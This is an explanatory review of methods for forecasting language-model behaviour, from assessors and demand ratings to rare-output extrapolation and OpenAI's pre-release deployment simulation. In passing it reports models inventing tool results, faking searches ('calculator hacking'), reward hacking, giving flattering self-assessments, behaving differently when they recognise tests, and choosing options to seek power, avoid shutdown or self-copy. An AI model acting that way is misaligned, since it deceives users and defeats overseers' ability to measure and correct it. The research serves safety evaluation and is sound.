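An assessor learns from a record of which questions a model got right and wrong, then estimates the model's chance of success on new ones. The record has to be long, and every new model needs its own. Pacchiardi, Cheke and Hernández-Orallo (2024), in *100 instances is all you need*, tried to avoid most of this work by reusing the records of older models. They chose a small set of reference questions that the older models had already answered, and trained a single assessor on each model's results on those questions and a list of numbers representing the text of the question to be forecast. To forecast a new model's results, they only had to test the model on the reference questions.

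Suppose a new model gets the arithmetic questions in the reference set right but fails most of the cause-and-effect questions. If older models with the same pattern also failed other cause-and-effect questions, the assessor will give the new model a low chance of getting those right.

Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the method on public results for 30 models and on results they collected by running OpenAI's models, up to an early 2024 version of GPT-4, on 22 reasoning datasets. On the kinds of questions it was trained on, the shared assessor did about as well as assessors trained on one model's full record. Reference questions chosen at random worked as well as those chosen by more elaborate methods.

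All the assessors did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of question. Pacchiardi and colleagues took this as a sign that language models are inherently hard to predict, but an assessor can also do badly because it missed a pattern that exists. An assessor that has only a numerical summary of the text may learn that the model tends to get questions resembling certain chemistry problems wrong, which doesn't help it make predictions for questions about law.

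### Predictability and accuracy together

A model that fails every question is perfectly predictable but useless. *PredictaBoard* therefore scores a model and its assessor as a pair. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and the model answers only the questions on which the assessor gives it a high enough chance of success. The pair's score is the largest share of questions the model can answer without exceeding that error rate.

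In a hypothetical example, model A gets 85% of questions right, but its assessor can't tell which ones and forecasts an 85% chance of success on every question. Model B gets only 60% right, but its assessor knows exactly which ones.

| Highest acceptable error rate | Questions A can answer | Questions B can answer |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 60% |
| 10% | None | 60% |
| 20% | All | 60% |

A user who can accept errors on 20% of the answers should choose A. A hospital with a limit of 5% can't use A at all, but it can give B 60% of its questions and have staff answer the rest. *PredictaBoard* reports scores for three such limits, and a single number that combines all possible cut-offs. It covers 41 models on MMLU-Pro, and also tests how well assessors handle unfamiliar questions, using 5,761 from another benchmark, BIG-Bench Hard.

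A low score can be due to the assessor as well as the model. If someone discovered that all of A's mistakes were on questions containing a negative, a new assessor could use that rule, and A could safely answer 85% of the questions under any of the three limits. The score is therefore only a lower bound on how predictable a model is.

People could take the same test, because an assessor that reads only the question sees what a person would see. However, *PredictaBoard*'s baselines are all programs. Carlini's players aren't a fair substitute for a human baseline, since they forecast answers to 28 unusual questions and didn't have thousands of graded answers to learn from.

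### Rating what a question demands

Zhou and colleagues had more success with unfamiliar questions in their 2026 *Nature* paper on general scales. Their assessor uses ratings of a question's demands on 18 scales, which run from 0 for no demand to 5 or more. Eleven scales cover mental abilities, such as logical reasoning or working out what other people believe, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. A further number gives the chance that a guess would be wrong, which is 75% for a question with four options.

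The time scale captures a kind of difficulty that people could easily overlook. Someone judging only the mathematics would rate ten simple sums no harder than one. But if a model gets each sum right 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all ten right only 82% of the time.

GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, following written instructions with examples for each level. Its ratings closely matched those five people had settled on after discussion (average agreement was 0.86, where 1 is perfect).

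The same scales describe models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 for knowledge of the natural sciences. Of the questions counted for that scale, it therefore answers most correctly at level 4 but fewer than half at level 5.

The next table shows some of the ratings for two questions from the study, one about a population and one about a 58-year-old male patient. The abilities in the last column belong to an imaginary model.

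| Scale | Population question | Medical question | Model's ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the relevant information | 2 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Logical reasoning | 1 | 3 | 4.0 |
| Knowledge of natural sciences | 0 | 4 | 4.3 |
| Knowledge of applied sciences, including medicine | 0 | 5 | 3.5 |

The population question demands no more than level 2 on any of the 18 scales, so the model will probably get it right. The medical question needs level 5 knowledge of applied sciences, and the model already fails half the time at level 3.5, so it will probably fail. Comparing a question's demands with the model's abilities also explains the forecast. Better reasoning wouldn't help the model much on the medical question, but a user who put the missing medical knowledge in the prompt might get a correct answer.

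For their main forecasts, Zhou and colleagues trained an assessor for each of 15 models instead of using this simple comparison. Each assessor turned a question's 19 numbers into a probability that the model would succeed. They compared these with two kinds of assessor that used the question's text. One was a fine-tuned language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and the other used an average of numbers representing the meanings of the words. The table shows AUROC averaged over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

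| Questions being forecast | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model | Averaged word meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| From tasks in the training data | 0.839 | 0.840 | 0.805 |
| From new tasks | 0.810 | 0.788 | 0.740 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.747 | 0.692 | 0.480 |

The last row is good evidence that forecasters can miss real regularities. All three assessors forecast the same models' results on the same questions. The assessor that used averaged word meanings did no better than chance at predicting success on a new benchmark, but the one that used demand ratings still separated many of the successes from the failures. Its probabilities on new benchmarks were also better calibrated, with an average error of about 4 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two. The poor results that Pacchiardi and colleagues had on unfamiliar questions may therefore reflect how they represented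 the questions as much as the models themselves.

The agreement on ratings suggests that people can recognise these demands when they are told what to look for. But rating is slow. The raters usually took 30 to 60 minutes to rate 50 questions on one scale, so rating one question on all 18 would take about 11 to 22 minutes. People would also have to learn how much each demand matters for a particular model, which the assessor learned from thousands of results. Nobody appears to have tested people on these questions with the same ratings and records.

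An AUROC of 0.84 over 63 tasks is also less impressive than it may look, because a forecaster can do well by knowing only how often the model is right on each task, without being able to tell questions from the same task apart. If half of the questions come from a task on which a model is right 90% of the time, and half from a task on which it is right 40% of the time, someone who forecasts 90% for every question from the first task and 40% for every question from the second gets an AUROC of 0.77. This is less of a concern for new benchmarks, where the assessor had no results from which to learn the averages.

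The method lost the most accuracy on reasoning models, which matters because many current models reason before they answer. AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks for GPT-4o, and from 0.853 to 0.710 for OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues think the main problem is a lack of training questions varied and hard enough to make such models fail. That is plausible, but a test with harder questions would have to confirm it.

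They also discarded 27% of their original questions, mostly because GPT-4o judged the question ambiguous or subjective or its official answer wrong, or because two grading models gave different verdicts on whether GPT-4o had answered correctly. The remaining questions were unusually clean, since chatbot users send many vague messages that would have failed these checks.

According to Microsoft's web page *ADeLe*, the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. The 2025 version of the study reports AUROCs of 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama-3.1-405B on familiar tasks, and 0.85 and 0.84 on new ones. If Microsoft's figure comes from the AUROCs for familiar tasks, it doesn't mean that 88% of the forecasts were right, and the figures for new tasks are slightly lower. If it is a share of correct forecasts, it should be compared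 with the 71% that someone would get for GPT-4o by always forecasting success.

### Inferring a belief from other answers

A forecaster who has seen several of a model's answers about a case may be able to predict the next one without knowing the correct answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, tested this on 500 cases in each of three areas. The models decided whether patients needed a test for kidney disease, predicted the results of social science experiments, and judged who was the werewolf in games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the player with a secret role.

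Each model received 16 prompts about every case. Three asked how likely something was, such as that a certain player was the werewolf. The other 13 asked for decisions, such as whether to vote the player out or whether to take a bet.

Their program assumes that a single number $z$ between 0 and 1 lies behind all 16 answers, and they interpret it as the model's degree of belief. If $p_j$ is the probability that the model says yes to decision $j$, then

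$$\ln\frac{p_j}{1-p_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

The program estimates $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ from about 320 other cases. Together, these two parameters determine how strong the belief must be before the model tends to say yes, and $\beta_j$ determines how abruptly it switches.

Suppose a bet wins four points if a player is the werewolf and loses one point otherwise. It is worth taking if the player has more than a 20% chance of being the werewolf. If the program has estimated that $\alpha_j$ is 4.16 and $\beta_j$ is 3, the model's chance of taking the bet passes 50% at exactly that point. The formula gives an 83% chance that the model will take the bet when its other answers imply a belief of 30%, and an 8% chance when they imply 10%.

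The program inferred a model's beliefs from its answers to the three probability questions and used them to predict its decisions. It also did the reverse, predicting the probability answers from beliefs inferred from the decisions. Smolin and Wilder measured its success with the concordance index, which extends AUROC to answers with more than two possible values. The program scored between 0.8 and 0.95 on highly capable models and much lower on weaker ones. For the best models, it achieved over 90% of its predictive performance with a single stated probability. People can therefore learn a lot about what a strong model will decide by first asking it how likely the event is.

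Weaker models were harder to forecast partly because their decisions depended on how a prompt described the choice. They often needed a stronger belief to say yes to a bet than to a decision with the same payoffs that didn't mention betting. GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the strongest models tested, showed little of this effect. Chance may also explain some of the difference, since all the models ran at temperature 1.

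It is also unclear how much the other answers add to what a reader could infer from the case itself. If a patient had very worrying results, almost any competent model would give a high probability of disease and recommend a test. A doctor could predict both from the patient's record without seeing any of the model's answers. Smolin and Wilder found that more flexible versions of their formula forecast no better, but comparing the formula's forecasts with forecasts made from the case alone would be more informative.

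Beliefs inferred from one run may not apply to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked the model for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in these probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The program generally forecast better from answers that followed the same reasoning than from answers that followed different reasoning. A user should therefore find it easier to predict a model's next decision in an ongoing conversation than its decision in a new one.

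These results can't be compared with those of Hong and Roth's participants, who saw one answer before predicting the answer to a changed question. Smolin and Wilder's program was given several answers about the same case and had learned from hundreds of others. Their method also applies only to single decisions that depend on a yes-or-no fact, so it may not work for long conversations or open-ended requests.

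### Asking the model about itself

An even simpler method is to ask the model what it would do. In *Looking Inward*, Binder and co-authors (2024) fine-tuned a model to predict features of its own replies to single prompts, such as whether it would give a word that starts with a vowel if asked to name an animal. They also fine-tuned a second model on the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted itself better than the second model did, which they interpreted as evidence that a model has access to information about itself that others can't get from its outputs. They found this advantage only on simple tasks.

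*Strangers to Themselves* comes to a much less favourable conclusion, based on nine tests of behaviour and 12 model set-ups. In one test, a model answers a question correctly, the user objects, and the researchers record how often the model abandons its answer. The model predicts this rate for a range of school and university subjects. Its score is the correlation between the predicted and actual rates, so it measures only how well the model predicts which subjects it gives way in more often. Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would never give way, whatever the subject, so its predictions gave no indication of where it does so more often.

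The study then asked the models the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". If models have information about themselves that they lack about other agents, their predictions should be worse on these questions. The table gives the average correlations across the nine tests.

| Information given to the model | Prediction about itself | Prediction about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
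| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Predictions about AI agents in general were at least as accurate in both cases. When the models saw the exact questions, the average of other models' predictions about themselves was even more accurate, with a correlation of 0.35. Seeing a record of its own past behaviour didn't give a model an advantage either. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for an outside model that read the same record.

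Asking a model about itself mainly made the answer more flattering. On tests of harmful behaviour, models given only a description estimated their own rate to be about 15 percentage points lower than the rate for AI agents in general.

On some of the tests, a model could predict its own behaviour well just from how language models usually behave. On a test of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, the average behaviour of other models had a correlation of 0.89 with a model's own behaviour. On a test of whether models break the policies they have to follow as agents, other models' behaviour was no guide (−0.09). Information specific to the model would have been most useful there, but models' predictions from a description had a correlation of only 0.01 with their own behaviour.

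The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they tested different kinds of forecast. A model can forecast whether its answer will start with a vowel by, in effect, working out the answer and checking the first letter. Forecasting how often it would back down in arguments about law requires the outcomes of many conversations, which no single computation in the network contains. *Strangers to Themselves* offers this explanation and some evidence for it. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on single prompts, the models' forecasts improved for single prompts but not for rates.

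Training on rates improved the models' forecasts of those rates, but it also changed how the models behaved. Suppose a model gives way in 40% of arguments and learns to forecast 40%. If the same training lowers the actual rate to 25%, the forecast matches only the model's earlier behaviour. A developer would have to measure the behaviour again after every round of training, and those measurements would be a better guide than the model's own forecast.

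What Binder's result proves about single prompts is still open to dispute, because the second model had learned from a limited number of the first model's replies and might have caught up if it had seen more. *Strangers to Themselves* calls its own comparison with other models' measured behaviour a stronger control, but that comparison concerns rates, so it doesn't show that a better-informed outsider would have matched Binder's models on single prompts.

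The forecasters in *Strangers to Themselves* were models and simple statistics. People could be asked to predict the same rates from the same descriptions, which would show whether they predict AI assistants' behavior better or worse than the models do. Until someone tries this, the low correlations are a reason to distrust a model's statements about itself, but they don't show how well its users would predict its behavior.

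### Reading the activations

*Context--Answer Metamodels* uses a network's activations on a prompt to forecast its activations during the reply. The forecasting programs were trained on 500,000 prompts, each with four replies from Qwen3.5-9B. They forecast the average of the activations at one layer over the whole reply. This avoids having to forecast the exact wording, because differently worded replies can have similar averages.

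To forecast a behaviour such as deception, the researchers first trained a classifier to recognise it from the activations of real replies. They then applied the classifier to the forecast activations. The baseline classifier predicted the behaviour directly from the activations for the prompt.

The measure was AUPRC, which summarises the share of flagged replies that show the behaviour as a forecaster flags more and more replies. Flagging at random gives a score about equal to the share of all replies that show the behaviour, so a score of 0.3 is poor if 30% of replies are deceptive and very good if 1% are. The test prompts came from WeirdChat, a catalogue of unexpected model behaviour, so scores on ordinary prompts could be quite different.

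Forecasts from one of the neural networks beat the baseline for all four groups of behaviour, but some of the gains were small. Where they were small, a simple classifier could predict the behaviour nearly as well from the prompt's activations. The researchers had not extensively checked GPT-6 Luna's grading against human judgements.

Some of the programs also forecast how much the replies to a prompt would vary between runs. For the best program, the correlation between the predicted and actual rankings of prompts by variation was 0.83 on ordinary chat prompts and 0.63 on WeirdChat. An organiser could use such forecasts to pick out unstable prompts before paying for repeated runs. The predicted amounts would need correcting, however, because the predicted variance was between 1.3 and 2 times the actual variance.

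Much of the useful information in a model's activations seems to concern the prompt rather than the model itself. When the researchers used activations from Qwen2.5, an older model, they could forecast the reply activations of Qwen3.5 and Google's Gemma 4 almost as well as with those models' own activations. The programs still had to learn from the newer models' replies, but they didn't need the newer models' activations on the prompt.

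People can't read activations, so no human test matches this one. A more useful comparison would be with a program that reads only the text of the prompt and learns from the same 500,000 examples. If it did as well as the programs that read activations, the patterns those programs rely on would be in the text, which people can also read.

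## Forecasting averages and rare outputs

Chance affects single replies but largely averages out over many prompts, so an average should be easier to forecast than a single reply. Averaging helps less when the forecast is for a model nobody has built yet, or for the rate of an output so rare that it has never appeared in a test.

### Scores of future models

In a contest in the summer of 2022, several groups forecast the best scores any model would reach by 30 June 2023 on two benchmarks. MATH has competition problems with free-form answers, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. The best scores on that date were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Models passed both scores long ago, but the contest still shows how well experienced forecasters judged progress a year ahead.

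Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, commissioned forecasts for these benchmarks in 2021, and the forecasters badly underestimated the first year's progress. They expected about 13% on MATH, and the best model reached 50%. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had put the chance of a lower score at 41%, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts were similar and, in Steinhardt's judgement, slightly better.

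Forecasters on another site, Hypermind, did worst. They had an extra month and could have read Steinhardt's published forecasts, but the MMLU result was still far above the range they thought likely. The MATH result fell within their range.

In a 2022 tournament, AI experts and superforecasters, who are generalists with strong forecasting records, made predictions for 2024 instead of 2023. Steinhardt therefore compared their forecasts with Metaculus's August 2023 forecasts for 2024, which had the benefit of an extra year of evidence. Metaculus gave a 50% chance that the best MMLU score would exceed the superforecasters' 95th percentile and a 30% chance that it would exceed the experts'. For MATH, the chances were 25% and 15%.

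The experts' main fault seems to have been overconfidence. Their median for MATH was 80%, almost the same as Steinhardt's 80.7%, but their 95th percentile was 95% and his was 97.5%. Metaculus gave only a 7% chance that the score would exceed his. The superforecasters' estimates were also generally too low. In the tournament's first round, their 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, apparently because they had missed the news about Minerva, a Google model that had just raised the best score from 7% to 50%.

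Many of the tournament's questions now have answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. Three of the measures were the benchmarks MATH, MMLU and QuALITY. The fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025. Superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%.

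These four misses are bad, but they probably shouldn't count as separate, because anyone who underestimates the pace of AI research will be too low on all four questions. The participants overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in capturing carbon dioxide from the air, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Over all 38 questions with known answers, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individual participants failed to beat either of two simple rules, which were to predict no change and to continue the current trend.

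More recent forecasts of AI progress have also been too low. In late 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of experts to forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 has since scored 33%, and concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

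The benchmark's problems change over time, so models could score lower on later sets, though the answer to the institute's question can't fall below 33%. A reader who commented on the report points out that the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the best earlier models had solved one each. A model that solves 14% of such problems on average would solve five or more out of 15 about 5% of the time, and the chance that at least one of several such models would do so is higher. Luck may explain part of the gap, but the institute asked for the best score, so forecasters should have allowed for lucky results.

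People who follow AI closely did better on five other benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which 421 people forecast the best scores on these benchmarks at the end of 2025. They were recruited mainly through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, and half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030.

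| Benchmark | Best score before 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (AI research; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 points, compared with 30 for a forecast of no change. However, these are medians of hundreds of forecasts, and in the 2022 tournament the median was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation.

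### Why the pace of progress is a different question

People forecasting next year's best score have to guess what companies will build, when they will release it and which results they will publish. Some forecasters who underestimated Cybench scores thought companies would avoid reporting high ones, because a model that is good at cybersecurity tasks might attract scrutiny. Steinhardt listed the improvements he expected on MATH, and most happened, but he forgot that new models would be trained on more data as well as being larger.

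None of this matters to someone forecasting an existing model's replies, because the model is finished. A superforecaster who had never heard of Minerva could have learned to predict its answers by studying some of them. The forecasting errors about MATH and MMLU are therefore weak evidence about how well people can forecast the outputs of a model they can use.

Being able to forecast a model's average score doesn't enable someone to forecast its individual answers. Someone who had correctly forecast the model's 69.6% score on MATH would still not have known which problems it would get right.

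### Outputs too rare to appear in a test

A developer can easily estimate the average rate of a common behaviour in a finished model's replies by running a sample of prompts and counting. Counting fails for rare behaviours. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions once in every 100,000 prompts, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 1% chance of showing this, but a million prompts will produce about ten cases.

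If the test finds nothing, the developer can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 0.3%, which still allows up to about 3,000 cases in a million prompts.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found a way to learn more from a test in which the behaviour never appears. They estimated each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that one run of the prompt produces the behaviour. A prompt that the model refuses on 998 of 1,000 runs would probably look safe in a single run, but its elicitation probability is 0.2%. Much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, so they studied how the highest probabilities grow as the number of prompts increases.

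They first convert each elicitation probability $p$ into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

A higher probability always gives a higher score. The conversion is useful because of extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the one called the Gumbel distribution. If $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$, then for high scores

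$$\ln S(\psi) \approx a\psi + b$$

This is a straight line, with a negative slope $a$ because fewer prompts reach higher scores. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test. In a test of 1,000 prompts, those ten cover the range from the top 1% to the top 0.1%. To find the score that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds, they set $S$ to $1/n$ and solve for the score, then convert it back into a probability:

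$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad p_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.1%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 1%. A line through these two points gives the other rows of the table.

| One prompt in | Has a score above | Has an elicitation probability above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −1.53 | 1% |
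| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.12 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −0.72 | 13% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | −0.31 | 26% |

Every tenfold increase in prompts adds 0.41 to the score. The developer would therefore expect the worst of 100,000 prompts to produce the behaviour on roughly one run in eight, even though hardly any prompt in the test did so on more than one run in 100. Small measurement errors can change the forecast substantially. If the second measured probability were 2% instead of 1%, the forecast for one prompt in 100,000 would rise from 13% to 29%.

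The same line can answer two other questions. One is what share of prompts will have an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%. The other is how likely the behaviour is to appear at least once if users send $n$ prompts and the model replies once to each:

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

The chance that at least one prompt elicits a rare output can be high even if no single prompt is likely to. With 100,000 prompts that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of eliciting it, the overall chance is 63%.

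### How accurate the extrapolation was

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts for each substance. The researchers made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with results from much larger samples. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the ten highest. The table gives the average error in powers of ten, so an error of 1 means the forecast was wrong by a factor of ten.

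| Quantity forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of prompts above a threshold | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Chance of at least one case, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The tail method clearly beat the baseline, but its average error of 1.7 corresponds to a factor of about 50. The errors varied widely, and 72% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute error still averaged less than two percentage points. Larger tests improved the forecasts, with 86% falling within a factor of ten when 900 prompts were used to forecast the worst of 90,000.

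For safety, underestimates are worse than overestimates. The tail method underestimated the worst prompt's probability 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

In most of these tests, the behaviour was one exact sentence containing the instructions, or one keyword in it. The researchers could calculate its probability from the model's token probabilities, which took much less computation than running the prompt repeatedly. But the model could give a user the same instructions in many other wordings. In a smaller and more realistic test, the researchers ran 10,000 prompts at least 100 times each on Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether the keyword appeared anywhere in the reply. The forecasts for the worst prompt were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 on average. In three quarters of cases, they were right about whether its elicitation probability would exceed 50%.

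The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy itself elsewhere. They varied the system prompt, for example making the model a medical or sales assistant, and forecast the highest probability of the bad option under any system prompt. The average error was 5 percentage points, or 14 points in the harder cases where no system prompt in the test had made the bad option the more likely one.

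All these forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones. The experiments met this assumption because the researchers drew the small and large samples from the same set. Real attackers change their prompts when they see what fails, and ordinary users find new uses for a new model. A line fitted to the test results can't account for kinds of prompts that were missing from the test.

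The longest extrapolations were also only about a thousandfold, because checking longer ones would have required too many prompts. A company that tests 1,000 prompts and then receives a billion would have to extrapolate a millionfold, using a line fitted to ten points.

### Forecasts checked after release

OpenAI has tested forecasts of its models' behaviour against what the models did in real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe the method in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take recent ChatGPT conversations from users who allow this use of their data, remove identifying information, and cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages. The unreleased model writes the next reply. A language model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the rate of each kind becomes the forecast. After release, the same grader examines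 the model's real conversations for comparison.

Models can often recognise specially written tests. If a model behaves better when it recognises one, its results will be a poor forecast of its behaviour with users. The method avoids this problem. When researchers asked GPT-5.2 to label conversations as real or as tests, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and nearly 100% of those from traditional evaluations as tests.

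The main trial concerned GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026. These are some of the forecasts, in cases per 100,000 replies, next to the rates for GPT-5.2, the previous model in the trial.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
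| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Presenting facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that half of its forecasts across several GPT-5 models were within a factor of 1.5 of the actual rate. The forecast for tool results was almost exact, even though the rate more than tripled. The worst miss was calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted that this would become much rarer, but it became three times as common, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21.

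A simple baseline, which forecast that every rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2, did about as well overall as the simulation. Williams and colleagues had recorded in advance the hypothesis that the simulation would do better. It beat the baseline for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score, a form of log loss, was slightly worse.

They point out that the simulation did better on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, beating the no-change forecast on eight of 11. It did so on only three of the other nine. The no-change forecast is easier to beat on those 11 because, by definition, it is wrong by at least a factor of 1.5 on each. They could also identify those behaviours only after the release, so a developer couldn't choose in advance to use the simulation only where it works best.

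The simulation was better than OpenAI's usual tests at predicting whether misbehaviour would become more or less common. Those tests use difficult prompts that made earlier models misbehave. Over three releases, the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the difficult prompts in seven. In three of their six failures, the difficult prompts produced no extremist content from either the old or the new model, so they gave no direction. As with the 1,000-prompt test above, a rate can change a good deal while a small test still finds nothing.

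OpenAI's summary calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered, but only the first set came before the model's release. The team registered that set on 6 March 2026, then made the simulation more realistic and registered a second set on 20 April, when the model had been in use for weeks. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the second set was still a fair test of the method. However, a company deciding whether to release GPT-5.4 would have had only the first set. Neither set had a significantly better average score than the no-change forecast.

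To find the source of the errors, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 write new replies in real GPT-5.4 conversations. Since the model and the conversations were the same, the simulated rates should have matched the actual ones, but they often didn't. The simulation must have differed from ChatGPT in some other way, and the researchers suspect the software they used to generate the replies. Without this problem, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

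That result is also relevant to extreme-value forecasts, which assume that later prompts will resemble earlier ones. The change in users' conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 caused fairly small errors. This is encouraging for ordinary use over a few months, but it doesn't cover attackers who adapt or a model with new abilities that people use in new ways.

Simulation can't find the rarest behaviours. OpenAI puts the limit at about one case in 200,000 messages, so a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably go unnoticed. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could include more of the conversations likely to cause trouble, then adjust the estimated rates to account for the oversampling.

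Outsiders, who can't use ChatGPT's private conversations, can repeat the test on public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies in about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection from 2023 and 2024. About 95% of the resulting forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate. Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations.

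The public data worked much worse for misbehaviour involving tools and longer tasks, such as lying about what a tool returned. Errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for other behaviours. WildChat consists mostly of short chatbot conversations, so it has few examples of the situations in which such misbehaviour occurs.
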